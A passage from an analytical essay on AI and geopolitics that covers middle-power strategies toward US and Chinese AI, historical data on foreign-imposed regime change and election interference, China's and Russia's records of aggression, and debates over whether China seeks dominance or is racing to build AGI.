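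American export controls on chips are the largest attempt so far to withhold AI technology from a rival. Chinese companies have found ways around them, and Ding warns that the controls may also speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. A large country can resist this kind of pressure in ways that Uganda cannot.

### What middle powers can do

Chatham House sets out four strategies for countries that can't compete with the United States or China.

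| Strategy | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in something other countries need | The Netherlands, with ASML's chipmaking machines | Needs large investments and a good guess about future demand |
| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
| Share costs and bargaining power with other countries | European Union | Large groups find it hard to coordinate |
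| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan | Expensive, technically difficult and likely to arouse suspicion |

Alignment comes closest to the Vassal's Wager, and Chatham House also calls it a bet. Chatham House advises countries that choose it to get written guarantees of access and to keep enough experts at home to monitor foreign systems and stop using them if the terms worsen. Hedging does more to reduce a supplier's leverage. Chatham House recommends that governments insist on systems that work with several suppliers' products, arrange replacements in advance, and build their own only where independence is essential, as in defence. Countries that specialise also have to keep control of what they build. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

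Besides the threat to supply China instead of the United States, Forethought suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for American AI companies and invest billions in those companies once they are publicly listed. It also suggests that they use American AI widely, so that losing them as customers would be expensive for those companies. But this could backfire, since a country that uses American AI widely would also suffer more from losing it.

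Forethought's most drastic idea is for allies to demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise of access. Forethought thinks this could happen only at a late stage, once everyone understood the stakes. By then the United States might no longer need its allies' chips, in which case it would have little reason to agree.

The two sets of advice conflict, because a country that aligns with the United States has to be a reliable partner, while Forethought's plan works only if the country might really defect. The threat to defect also requires China to be an acceptable supplier, which is doubtful for a democracy that fears Chinese control.

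Most of Huawei's customers have no company like ASML to give them bargaining power, and few of the engineers that hedging requires. Segal doubts that even middle powers can achieve AI sovereignty, let alone developing economies. Poorer countries' best protection may be that China and the United States both want to sell to them, so they can turn to one if the other asks for too much.

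## The historical record of states taking control of foreign governments

States have overthrown each other's governments for centuries. That history is mostly evidence about whether an authoritarian state with powerful AI would try to do the same, and whether its control would last.

### How often states overthrow foreign governments

Foreign-imposed regime change means that one state removes or replaces the government of another. The political scientist Alexander Downes has compiled a worldwide list of cases. According to Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*, the list contains about 120 leaders whom foreign states forced out between 1816 and 2011, or one every 20 months on average. The United States removed about 35 of them, more than any other country, and about 20 of those 35 were in Latin America or the Caribbean.

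Downes lists only leaders who fell, so his data can't show how often such attempts fail. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) includes failures, but it covers only American attempts during the Cold War. She found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a collection of reviews of the book, reports that the United States replaced the targeted leader in only 39 percent of the covert attempts, or about 25 of them.

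Success depended heavily on the method. Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, a late 2025 article, write that secret support for dissidents toppled the government only about 10 percent of the time. American plots to kill foreign leaders, most famously Fidel Castro, repeatedly failed. Coups worked more often, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. But removing a leader didn't guarantee influence over who replaced him. When assassins killed the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo in 1961, his son took power instead of the plotters the United States had backed, and Washington then had to force the son into exile.

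Military threats have brought down governments only in tiny states that a great power could easily overrun. Stalin removed the leaders of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania this way in 1940. When Downes and O'Rourke were writing, the United States had never ousted a foreign leader with air power alone. On 28 February 2026, barely an hour after the first American and Israeli missiles hit Iran, President Trump told Iranians to "seize control of your destiny" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

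A failed attempt at regime change can leave the attacker worse off. Field (2026), in *Trump wants regime change in Iran*, cites the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, which strengthened Cuba's ties to the Soviet Union. O'Rourke found that governments that survived an American attempt were more likely to clash militarily with the United States afterwards, and that their policies moved further from American preferences.

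American attempts to overthrow foreign governments were most likely to succeed against weak states that were democracies and US allies. If the same is true of other great powers, a small democracy that makes the Vassal's Wager should worry about its protector at least as much as about the protector's rival. A Chinese attempt to overthrow the US government would lack two of these advantages, since the United States is neither weak nor an ally of China.

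### Interference in elections

Great powers have interfered in elections far more often than they have overthrown governments. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) counts cases in which a state deliberately tried to help or hurt one side in another country's election, at actual or potential cost to itself. It lists 117 such cases between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They affected about one in nine of the world's competitive elections for national leadership. By another count, the two powers carried out 18 regime changes by invasion or coup in the same period.

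Nearly two-thirds of the interventions were secret, and many involved much more than propaganda. For example, the Soviet Union gave up an important military base in Finland before the 1956 election. In the Philippines in 1953, the Americans drugged a candidate just before a major press conference.

Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* estimates that a great power's help raised its favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average. Open help raised it by about 5.4 points and secret help by about 2.3, although the estimate for secret help is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Soviet and Russian help had about as large an effect as American help, but that estimate is also uncertain because there were so few cases.

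Levin thinks open help works better because a great power can promise or threaten things no local politician can. Before Yugoslavia's 2000 election, the United States publicly promised to lift its sanctions if President Slobodan Milošević lost. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Levin 2017) estimates that without American help, Milošević and his main opponent would have been nearly level in the first round. Instead, the opponent won outright with 51.7 percent of the vote.

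A three-point gain for one candidate can move the margin between two candidates by six points. In the earlier rough calculation, a foreign state whose chatbots reached 5 percent of voters moved the margin by at most a third of a point. Money and promises therefore look much more effective than AI persuasion at that scale. A state that became very rich through AI might gain more influence over foreign elections from its wealth than from its chatbots.

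But Levin's average comes from elections in which the great powers chose to intervene. He argues that they avoid backing hopeless candidates, and that candidates who expect to win refuse help because they would owe something in return. Most interventions should therefore happen in close races. The foreign power also needs a willing local party, since it can rarely create a significant one itself.

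Winning one election doesn't seem to give a foreign power lasting control. About 44 percent of the interventions were in countries where the same power had interfered before, and the United States intervened in Italy eight times. Governments may have repeated the method because it worked well, but the repeats also show that one intervention wasn't enough.

In *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, Levin (2025) extended his count of great-power interventions in foreign elections to 2014 and added older cases he had missed. These additions raised the total by 37 percent, to about 160. He found no sign that interventions had become more or less effective after the Cold War.

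### Do imposed governments last and obey?

Nearly half of the leaders whom foreign states put in power later lost it by force, according to Downes and O'Rourke. Al Majalla reports that a third of all regime changes led to civil war within ten years. If leaders installed by covert American operations had been forced out at the same rate as other foreign-installed leaders, about one covert attempt in five would have produced a leader who wasn't later removed by force. This estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of cases. Leaders who stay in power also don't necessarily obey the state that installed them.

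*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) gives two main reasons for this record. Overthrowing a government sometimes makes its army fall apart, which leaves thousands of armed men free to start an insurgency. The new leader also has to please both the foreign power and his own people, who usually want different things, so he either turns his people against him or stops being useful to the foreign power. In a review of the book, the political scientist James Lee Ray notes that the worst results tend to follow when the intervener changes only the leader and doesn't build new institutions.

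O'Rourke's evidence on whether installed governments obey is even more discouraging for a state seeking control. Governments that the United States installed were no more likely than others to vote with it at the United Nations, adopt similar foreign policies or increase their trade with it. Over the following decade, they were also no less likely to have a military confrontation with it than countries whose governments it had never tried to overthrow.

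That comparison may make regime change look less useful than it was. Governments usually become targets because they are hostile, so if a former enemy becomes no more troublesome than the average country, the intervener has gained something. There are other doubts about the statistics. Ray thinks Downes could have chosen better control variables, and an essay from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, questions the evidence for Downes and O'Rourke's claim that regime change doesn't improve relations.

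The best-known successes are West Germany and Japan after 1945. The Belfer Center adds France, Belgium and the Netherlands, where the Allies restored democratic governments that Germany had driven out. But these cases count as successes because they produced stable democracies, which is nearly the opposite of government capture. The United States controlled Japan's government during the occupation, then handed power back in 1952. It later had to compete for influence like any other outsider, and Japan ranks second, after Italy, in Levin's list of countries where the United States interfered in elections.

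Soviet control of Eastern Europe is the best modern evidence that capture can last. For about 40 years after the Second World War, most governments in the region made their most important decisions within limits set in Moscow. The Soviet Union kept troops in several of these countries, and it invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when their leaders exceeded those limits. Yugoslavia, which had no Soviet garrison, broke away in 1948. The communist governments fell within months in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them.

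AI might change the odds of controlling a foreign government mainly by reducing the resources it takes. The United States couldn't control Iraq with more than 150,000 troops, but an occupier with good surveillance and autonomous drones might need far fewer. A puppet ruler would also have less need to please his own people if machines did his policing. He might then use the machines to resist his patron, unless the patron could switch them off. No state has tried this, so there is no historical evidence on whether it would work. Past failures show that an occupier would have to solve a political problem as well as win a war.

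In Venezuela, the United States has tried to control a government without replacing it. Before the United States seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, he had offered to open his country's oil and gold projects to American companies and redirect oil exports from China to the United States. Afterwards the acting leader, Delcy Rodríguez, remained in office, and Trump warned that she would pay "a very big price" if she didn't do what was right, Fortune (2026) reports. Downes thought the operation might end up removing the regime's leader without a full regime change, according to Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026).

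According to the headline of a September 2026 article by the analyst Daniel DePetris, Venezuela had "bent to U.S. will". If so, a threat worked against a country much larger than the Baltic states, which is evidence against Downes and O'Rourke's pessimism about such methods. But the threat is credible because American forces have already seized one president, and less than a year of compliance is too short to show lasting control.

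### Are authoritarian states more aggressive?

Critics of Amodei's position object that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, and that other countries should worry instead about whether it is aggressive. The datasets give this objection some support, since the country that has removed the most foreign leaders is a democracy.

These findings don't show that democracies are more aggressive than autocracies, however. For much of the period, the United States was also the most powerful country in the world, with more opportunities to intervene than any other. O'Rourke studied only the United States, and Levin studied only two countries. A fair test would compare democracies and autocracies with similar power and similar disputes.

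Researchers have found that democracies very rarely go to war with each other. They disagree much more about whether democracies are more peaceful in general, because democracies fight many wars against autocracies. Democracies have also acted covertly against other democracies. The United States overthrew Guatemala's elected government in 1954 and supported the coup against Chile's in 1973.

Voters don't always restrain a democratic government either. In a September 2025 poll that Downes and O'Rourke cite, 53 percent of Americans opposed using military force to overthrow Maduro, but the US government seized him four months later.

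The type of autocracy seems to matter more than the distinction between autocracy and democracy in explaining which states start military conflicts. Jessica Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) groups dictatorships by whether other members of the elite could hold the leader to account, and by whether those people were civilians or military officers. According to the book, civilian regimes with a powerful elite were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies, while military juntas and regimes in which nobody could restrain the leader were more likely to.

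A state's internal politics therefore matter to its neighbours. Mao Zedong could do largely as he liked, while the leaders who followed him had to keep senior colleagues on their side. Xi Jinping has moved China back towards one-man rule. The legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and he has purged many senior generals. If Weeks is right, these changes make China more dangerous than it was under his immediate predecessors, regardless of developments in AI.

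AI could make the problem worse. Amodei expects it to free dictators from depending on people who might refuse their orders. A ruler who no longer needed generals and party officials would also have less reason to listen when they advised him against a war. But Weeks studied military conflicts of all kinds, and most were about territory or prestige rather than control of a foreign government.

### China's record

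Panickssery argues that China is not aggressive at all. He claims that it has never attacked a country it doesn't border or covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. The main cases since the Communists took power in 1949 are more mixed than he claims.

| Case | What China did | Did it try to replace a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Tibet, 1950–1959 | Defeated Tibet's army, imposed an agreement in 1951 and dissolved its government in 1959 | Yes, if Tibet counts as foreign |
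| Korea, 1950–1953 | Rescued North Korea's government and briefly captured Seoul | Partly, because it hoped for a time to win the whole peninsula for the North |
| India, 1962 | Won a month-long border war, then gave up much of the land it had taken | No |
| Insurgencies in South-East Asia, 1950s–1980s | Gave communist rebels money, training or weapons | Yes |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Invaded for about four weeks, then withdrew | No |
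| South China Sea, since 1974 | Seized islands and reefs and built military bases on some of them | No |
| Taiwan, since 1949 | Shelled outlying islands, fired missiles nearby and rehearsed blockades | Yes |

Panickssery's claim about countries that China doesn't border is wrong. Chinese troops took South Korea's capital in January 1951 and held it for about ten weeks, and the Chinese navy took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974. Neither country bordered China. The claim covers all of Chinese history, so Admiral Zheng He's expedition to Sri Lanka also counts against it. He defeated a king there around 1411 and brought him back to China as a prisoner.

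Even a corrected version of the claim would reassure few people in Asia, because China has land borders with 14 countries.

The claim about covert overthrow is wrong for Mao's era. China helped communist rebels in Burma, Malaya, Thailand and elsewhere, and most of them lost. In Cambodia its allies, the Khmer Rouge, took power in 1975, but Andrew Mertha's *Brothers in Arms* (2014), a study of Chinese aid to the regime, concludes that Beijing got little influence over its policies in return. After Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979, China spent the next decade arming them against the new government.

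China had similar trouble with North Korea, whose government it had saved. In 1956, while Chinese troops were still in the country, China and the Soviet Union sent senior officials to make Kim Il-sung reinstate rivals he had purged. He agreed, then resumed the purge once the pressure eased.

Panickssery also claims, more narrowly, that China has almost no history of backing palace coups abroad, unlike the United States, Russia and France. As far as anyone outside China knows, this is right, and Beijing had largely stopped helping foreign rebels by the 1990s. But researchers know much less about China's secret operations than about those of its rivals. Levin could include the Soviet Union because a KGB archivist smuggled out summaries of its files, but he had no such source for China. A Canadian public inquiry did find that China had meddled in the country's 2019 and 2021 elections, though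 without changing which party formed the government.

His claim about borders is the strongest. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), M. Taylor Fravel finds that China offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often accepting less than half of the contested land. Fravel also finds that China was most willing to compromise when its rulers faced trouble at home and needed their neighbours' cooperation, so a more secure regime might be less generous. China has already been much less willing to compromise at sea. It rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and its coast guard has since used water cannon on Philippine ships.

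The figures for bases and spending are roughly correct, but they are weaker evidence than Panickssery suggests. China has one acknowledged base of its own abroad, in Djibouti, and in 2025 it opened a joint military centre at Cambodia's Ream naval base. Its military spending is about 1.7 percent of GDP by the usual outside estimate, half the American share. But because China's economy is so large, this came to around $314 billion in 2024, more than any country except the United States spent. The small share of GDP is some evidence that China isn't preparing for world conquest, but it doesn't mean that a neighbour with an economy smaller than China's military budget is safe.

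Panickssery also quotes Henry Kissinger's view that China, unlike the United States, doesn't try to spread its institutions. This fits today's China much better than Mao's, which trained revolutionaries from several continents. China changed this much within a few decades, so it could presumably change back.

Taiwan is the main case in which China wants to control another government. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near the island before its first direct presidential election, apparently to scare voters away from Lee Teng-hui, who won with 54 percent of the vote. China's threats have become larger and more frequent since then, but it has not invaded. A takeover of Taiwan would count as government capture under the definition used here, even though Beijing regards the island as part of China.

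China's record gives Taiwan good reason to worry about losing control of its government, and India and the Philippines good reason to worry about losing territory. It provides very little evidence that China wants to choose who governs the United States, Britain or Kenya.

### Russia's record

Russia has tried much harder than China to choose its neighbours' governments. In December 1979 Soviet forces killed Afghanistan's leader, Hafizullah Amin, and installed a rival, whom Moscow replaced in 1986. The communist government lasted about three years after Soviet troops withdrew in 1989 and fell soon after Russian aid stopped.

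In January 2022 the British government said that Moscow was considering installing a pro-Russian politician in Kyiv. The next month Russia sent armoured columns towards the city and landed airborne troops at an airfield just outside it. Ukraine's government stayed in the capital, and by early April the Russian troops had retreated from the area. Russia had failed to remove the government of a much smaller neighbour. Ray contrasts the unusual obstacles Russia met with the American-led wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, where removing the government was easy but replacing it was hard.

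Russia has had more success in Belarus. After mass protests in 2020, President Alexander Lukashenko turned to Moscow for money and security help. In 2022 he let Russian troops attack Ukraine from Belarus. Russia gained this influence by protecting a ruler rather than overthrowing him, and a supplier of AI surveillance might gain influence in the same way.

Russia's behaviour is a problem for threat models that focus on whichever state leads in AI. It has the clearest recent record among authoritarian states of trying to capture governments but has no frontier AI, while China, which has much better AI, hasn't openly tried in decades to install a government outside the territory it claims. Good open-weight or stolen models could help Russia with drones and hacking. But its attempt to take Kyiv failed because of Ukrainian resistance and its own poor planning and logistics, including fuel shortages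 that a better chatbot would not have solved.

### Do aims grow with power?

The best reply to the argument from China's record is that countries become more ambitious as they become stronger. Panickssery raises this point himself with the example of the United States in 1895, which had a huge economy and a tiny army. In 1898 the United States defeated Spain, took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico, and annexed Hawaii. Most of the 35 foreign leaders it removed lost power after that year.

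The example is less clear-cut than it looks. The United States had already taken half of Mexico in the 1840s, and in 1893 American marines had landed in Hawaii while settlers overthrew its queen. A careful observer in 1895 would have seen a country that expanded wherever resistance was weak. The United States has also not conquered Canada, though it probably could have done so at any time in the last century.

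China's history since 1949 also fits the theory poorly. It supported the most foreign insurgencies under Mao, when it was poor. Since its last full-scale war, in 1979, its economy has grown dozens of times larger and its navy has become the largest in the world by number of ships. It has become more aggressive at sea and around Taiwan, as the theory predicts, but it hasn't resumed trying to overthrow distant governments. This could be because other powers, above all the United States, still make that too dangerous. If so, a large Chinese lead in AI might remove the restraint.

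The commenter on Panickssery's essay assumed such a lead, large enough that conquest would require almost no sacrifice. No state has ever had a lead that large. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

The United States did not use its monopoly on atomic weapons to take over the Soviet Union or any other country, although some people wanted it to use that advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Stalin was not very intimidated by the monopoly. While it lasted, Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June.

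This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the American nuclear monopoly never made conquest easy. The country had about 13 nuclear weapons in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Its bombers would have had to fight their way to their targets, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Superintelligence, as Amodei describes it, would be a far greater advantage.

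During those four years, the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947 and gave the Philippines independence in 1946. A government determined to rule the world would have used the time to turn its lead into an overwhelming one. Around the end of the monopoly, the United States did begin trying to topple communist governments covertly, starting with Albania's, and failed. So it was interested in changing other governments when that seemed to take little effort or risk, but it didn't treat its lead as a chance to control all of them.

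The American example therefore counts against the claim that any state would take over the world if it could. It is less reassuring about China, because the country with the nuclear monopoly was a democracy with a war-weary public. In the same years Stalin, who had no nuclear weapons, installed obedient governments across most of the territory his army had occupied, where hardly anyone could stop him. He left Finland, which his army had not occupied, with its own elected government. His choices suggest that even a very ambitious dictator weighs the difficulty and risks of a takeover, and takes what he can get easily.

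## Documents and statements about what China and Russia want

A state's past conduct may be a poor guide to what it would do with much more power, so analysts also study what its leaders say and write. Analysts disagree about whether China's or Russia's leaders want to dominate other governments, and about whether they are trying to build AGI to do so. These questions are separate because a government could seek dominance through warships and loans instead, or could spend heavily on AGI only to grow its economy.

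### A plan to displace the United States

Rush Doshi, who went on to work on China policy in the Biden White House, has made one of the most detailed cases that China wants dominance. Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, argues that China has followed three strategies in turn to displace the United States, first as the leading power in Asia and then as the leading power in the world. Paul (2021), in *What Biden’s Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, a critical review of the book, summarises them:

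- **Blunting:** The Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was their main threat. They bought weapons suited to keeping American forces away from China's coast, and they stalled regional organisations that Washington might have used against them.
- **Building:** After the financial crisis of 2008, Chinese leaders thought the United States was weaker. China acquired aircraft carriers, opened its base in Djibouti, paid for infrastructure abroad and founded an international bank.
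- **Expansion:** Donald Trump's rise and then the pandemic persuaded them that the West was in decline, and they began to seek leadership worldwide.

Doshi collected Communist Party texts from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan and, according to Diplomatic Courier, sorted them by quality and by how close they were to power, so a leader's speech to party officials counts for more than a professor's article. He also looked for signs of the strategy in China's security institutions and behaviour, according to Mastro's (2022) review. This is sensible because a text about keeping the American navy at a distance is more believable if China then buys submarines and mines.

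But Doshi chose which passages to quote, and the party publishes so much that a determined reader could find support for several strategies. Paul finds him convincing on the first two periods and much less so on the third. The evidence for global aims includes Xi's statements that China is moving closer to the centre of the world stage and will become a leading country in "comprehensive national strength and international influence". Paul points out that a country can want to be a leading power without wanting to be the only one. He works for the Quincy Institute, which favours a less military American foreign policy, but readers can check his objection against the quotations.

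Even if Doshi is right about all three periods, the outcome for the United States would be defeat in a cold war rather than capture of its government. In the Chinese-led order that Doshi describes, Beijing splits American alliances, leads in technologies such as AI, has military bases around the world and has "partial hegemony" over developing countries that depend on its loans and trade. Those countries would be at greater risk than the United States, because Beijing might well decide some of their policies.

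### Counting phrases in party newspapers

In *What Does China Want?*, the political scientists Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that China is a "status quo power" that worries more about the stability of its own regime than about anything abroad. They think it cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and that these aims date back at least to the 19th century and have not grown with its power.

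*What Does China Want?* uses software to analyse 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. According to the introduction, reprinted in Pekingnology, its main sources are the party's newspaper *People's Daily*, its policy magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. The paper concentrates on three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

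Other researchers can repeat a count like this, which they can't do with one scholar's selection of quotations. But the result depends on which phrases the researchers count, and one of these three is a denial of ambition. Frequency is also a poor measure of a phrase's importance, because a leader needs to announce a decision only once, while a party newspaper may repeat a slogan thousands of times.

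In 2026 *International Security*, the journal that had published the article, printed four critical letters and a reply (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, in *Correspondence*). In one letter, the scholars Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that searching for "the United States" misses many of Beijing's attacks on it, because Chinese officials usually use euphemisms such as "certain countries". Another argument in the letters is that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it now pursues them faster and takes more risks, as its clashes with its neighbours show. That change matters to the Philippines at least as much as whether the goals are new.

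Reading every text by hand avoids the problem of euphemisms, though it takes far longer. Carothers and Freedman did this with 1,761 *People's Daily* editorials about the United States from 2003 to 2022 and found a sustained rise in criticism. This suggests that the party's public attitude to the United States has changed more than its denials of ambition indicate. The rise in criticism doesn't establish what China wants, because a government could publish such editorials whether it feared the United States or hoped to replace it.

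In his own letter, Doshi accuses Kang and his colleagues of choosing evidence in a way that makes it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. In Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, Minran Liu of the University of Queensland accepts that this is an important criticism but asks what would happen if it were applied to both sides. Hawks see proof of ambition when China builds missiles, complains about American ones, or tries to push the US Navy further from its coast. Liu asks them what evidence would change their minds. Liu also distinguishes between wanting to dominate East Asia, wanting to dominate the world, wanting more influence over Australia, and preparing to invade it. Evidence for one of these aims does not establish the others.

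The two sides disagree less about Taiwan than they seem to. Kang and his colleagues write that China doesn't threaten the existence of its neighbours, but they exclude places it already claims. They count Taiwan among the parts of China that "the rest of the region has agreed are Chinese". Most governments in the region don't recognise Taiwan as a state, but it governs itself, and few of its people want Beijing to govern them. So even in the most reassuring study of Chinese aims, there is one government that China openly wants to control.

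### What official language can reveal

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the data show only "what China says it wants". Kang and his colleagues admit that they can't rule out empty rhetoric, but reply that the party teaches the same message in primary schools, so it at least wants its own people to believe the message. Gruffydd-Jones answers that the party's leaders may still believe something different.

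The newsletter Pekingnology defends Kang with a different argument. It says the Chinese government has told 1.4 billion people for decades that China will never seek hegemony, so visibly seeking it would hurt the government politically. This is probably true, but the damage may be small because the government also controls the news and can describe a takeover as liberation or self-defence. One of Pekingnology's readers points out that states rarely announce that they want to dominate others before they try. Imperial Japan promised Asia a "co-prosperity sphere" free of Western imperialism.

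China's history gives a reason to be cautious about taking its official statements at face value. Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in April 1974 that if China ever became a superpower and bullied other countries, the people of the world should help the Chinese people overthrow it. At the time, China was arming communist rebels against several governments in South-East Asia. *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy* (Mattis, 2021) begins with Deng's speech.

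Official statements can reveal a government's aims and still mislead about its plans, as Russia's did before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In July 2021 Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. His officials spent the following winter denying that Russia planned to invade.

Putin's essay was a good guide to which country he thought he had a right to control, though it didn't indicate when or how he would act. Chinese leaders talk about Taiwan in much the same way. Xi's statements about China's place at the centre of the world stage are far vaguer and include no claim to govern Japan or the United States.

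Private documents would be better evidence, but few reach the public, and those that do support both sides. In a leaked 2013 directive known as Document No. 9, the party leadership warned officials about Western ideas such as constitutional democracy and a free press. The directive suggests that the party's fear of subversion is real, since the leadership expressed it when it didn't expect foreigners to be reading. But in a speech to senior officials in January 2013, which the party published only in 2019, Xi described a long contest in which socialism would eventually defeat capitalism. In a widely used English translation, he speaks of preparing for a future in which China will have "the dominant position", but the Chinese is closer to "win the advantage", which is a more ordinary ambition.

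As Xi left the Kremlin in March 2023, he made a remark to Putin about changes unseen in a century, and its meaning also depends on the translation. English versions differ over whether he claimed that the two countries were driving these changes or proposed that they should. In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, the American hawks Pottinger and Gallagher argue about the wording with Doshi, who shares much of their view of the Chinese threat.

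Chinese scholars sometimes speak more freely than officials, though not about everything. In *What Does China Want?*, a podcast interview with Kang and his co-authors, Kuo (2025) quotes Da Wei of Tsinghua University on whether China would fill the gap left by Trump's retreat from global leadership. Da doubts that China is eager to become the world's leading country or capable of it. This fits Kang's view, but if Da believed the opposite, he would have had good reasons not to say so in public.

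### What American intelligence agencies conclude

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an unclassified summary each year of what US intelligence agencies have concluded from sources that include intercepted messages, informants and newspapers. In the latest, released on 18 March 2026, the agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and describe China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They also note that armed forces are using AI in combat.

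"The most capable competitor" is a judgement about China's abilities, not about what China would do if it won. The 2025 assessment was more specific about China's aims. According to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*, the agencies wrote that Beijing seeks to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030 and was making "steady but uneven" progress on capabilities it could use to capture Taiwan.

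The 2030 date also appears in a plan that the Chinese government published in 2017, so this part of the assessment may not depend on any secret source. Wanting to be the top AI power, as the United States also does, is a much more modest aim than wanting to use AI to control other governments. In these passages, the agencies describe China as preparing to capture only one government, Taiwan's.

The public summaries are limited evidence for either side. The agencies leave out their sources, so outsiders can't tell whether a sentence is based on an intercepted conversation or a newspaper. The agencies also choose which topics to include. Defense One reports that the 2026 assessment left out disinformation, even though foreign states were still running covert campaigns in American politics.

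### Is the Chinese state racing to AGI?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report in November 2024. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

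The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence of Helberg's claim and found none. Helberg didn't reply to his request for comment. Lovely writes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found basic mistakes, such as references to OpenAI as a model and to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These mistakes make the commission look careless about AI, but they have no bearing on what China is doing.

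Lovely then looks at China's 2017 AI plan, which many hawks cite because it aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's targets included an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. That is less than a quarter of the $827 billion that forecasters in 2024 expected the world market to reach by 2030. Lovely concludes that the government was aiming for ordinary industrial growth, since AGI would presumably be worth far more.

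This part of his argument is weaker than his reading of the commission's report. The 1 trillion yuan covers only the core AI industry, and the same plan sets a target of 10 trillion for related industries. The plan also came out five years before ChatGPT, when few governments were thinking about AGI. More recently, in April 2023, the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing's city government announced measures to promote it the following month. The phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include any modern chatbot. Neither reading implies a race to build AGI before the United States does.

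Lovely argues that if the commission had good evidence of such a programme in China, it would have put that evidence in the report. He says he isn't claiming that no programme exists.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied with evidence that supports Lovely, summarising what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu has long predicted that China will overtake the West in science, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions. He reported that nobody there was interested in an AI arms race, and that no one would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit approval from the top. He said Chinese leaders were more worried about chips, Taiwan and the ageing population. They were quietly confident that if the Americans built something important, China could copy it within a few years and sell it more cheaply.

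Gwern then asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. Gwern argues that once AGI existed, Xi would see that he had made a terrible mistake, declare an emergency and start a race of his own. The United States would have a year to hack or bomb Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and Gwern doubts that anyone calling for a race has decided which. If this is right, China's present lack of interest in AGI is weak evidence of what it would want after another country had built it. But China would be starting late, with a fraction of the leader's computing power.

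Hsu's report is one visitor's account of private conversations. It also predates the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, which made AI a matter of national pride in China. A month later, Xi invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting with the country's leading entrepreneurs.

### Chinese policy since DeepSeek

The Chinese state has since taken AI more seriously, mostly as a tool for factories, hospitals and offices. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan, "AI+", to spread AI through the economy. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, which China could achieve without building AGI.

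In its proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the party's Central Committee called for AI+ in science, industry, culture, public services and government, and wanted China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications. The phrase describes a competition over who uses AI best.

Xi has mostly spoken in the same way. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and software and for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. He also warned that AI brings unprecedented risks. That July, he complained that every province wanted to invest in the same few industries, including AI and computing power. This suggests that he does not believe AGI will decide the future of the world. A leader who did might still complain about duplication, but he would be unlikely to worry that the country was building too many data centres.

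The heads of Chinese AI companies sound much more like their American rivals. Liang has said in interviews that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, with superintelligence as the final goal. But in January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20 percent chance that any Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

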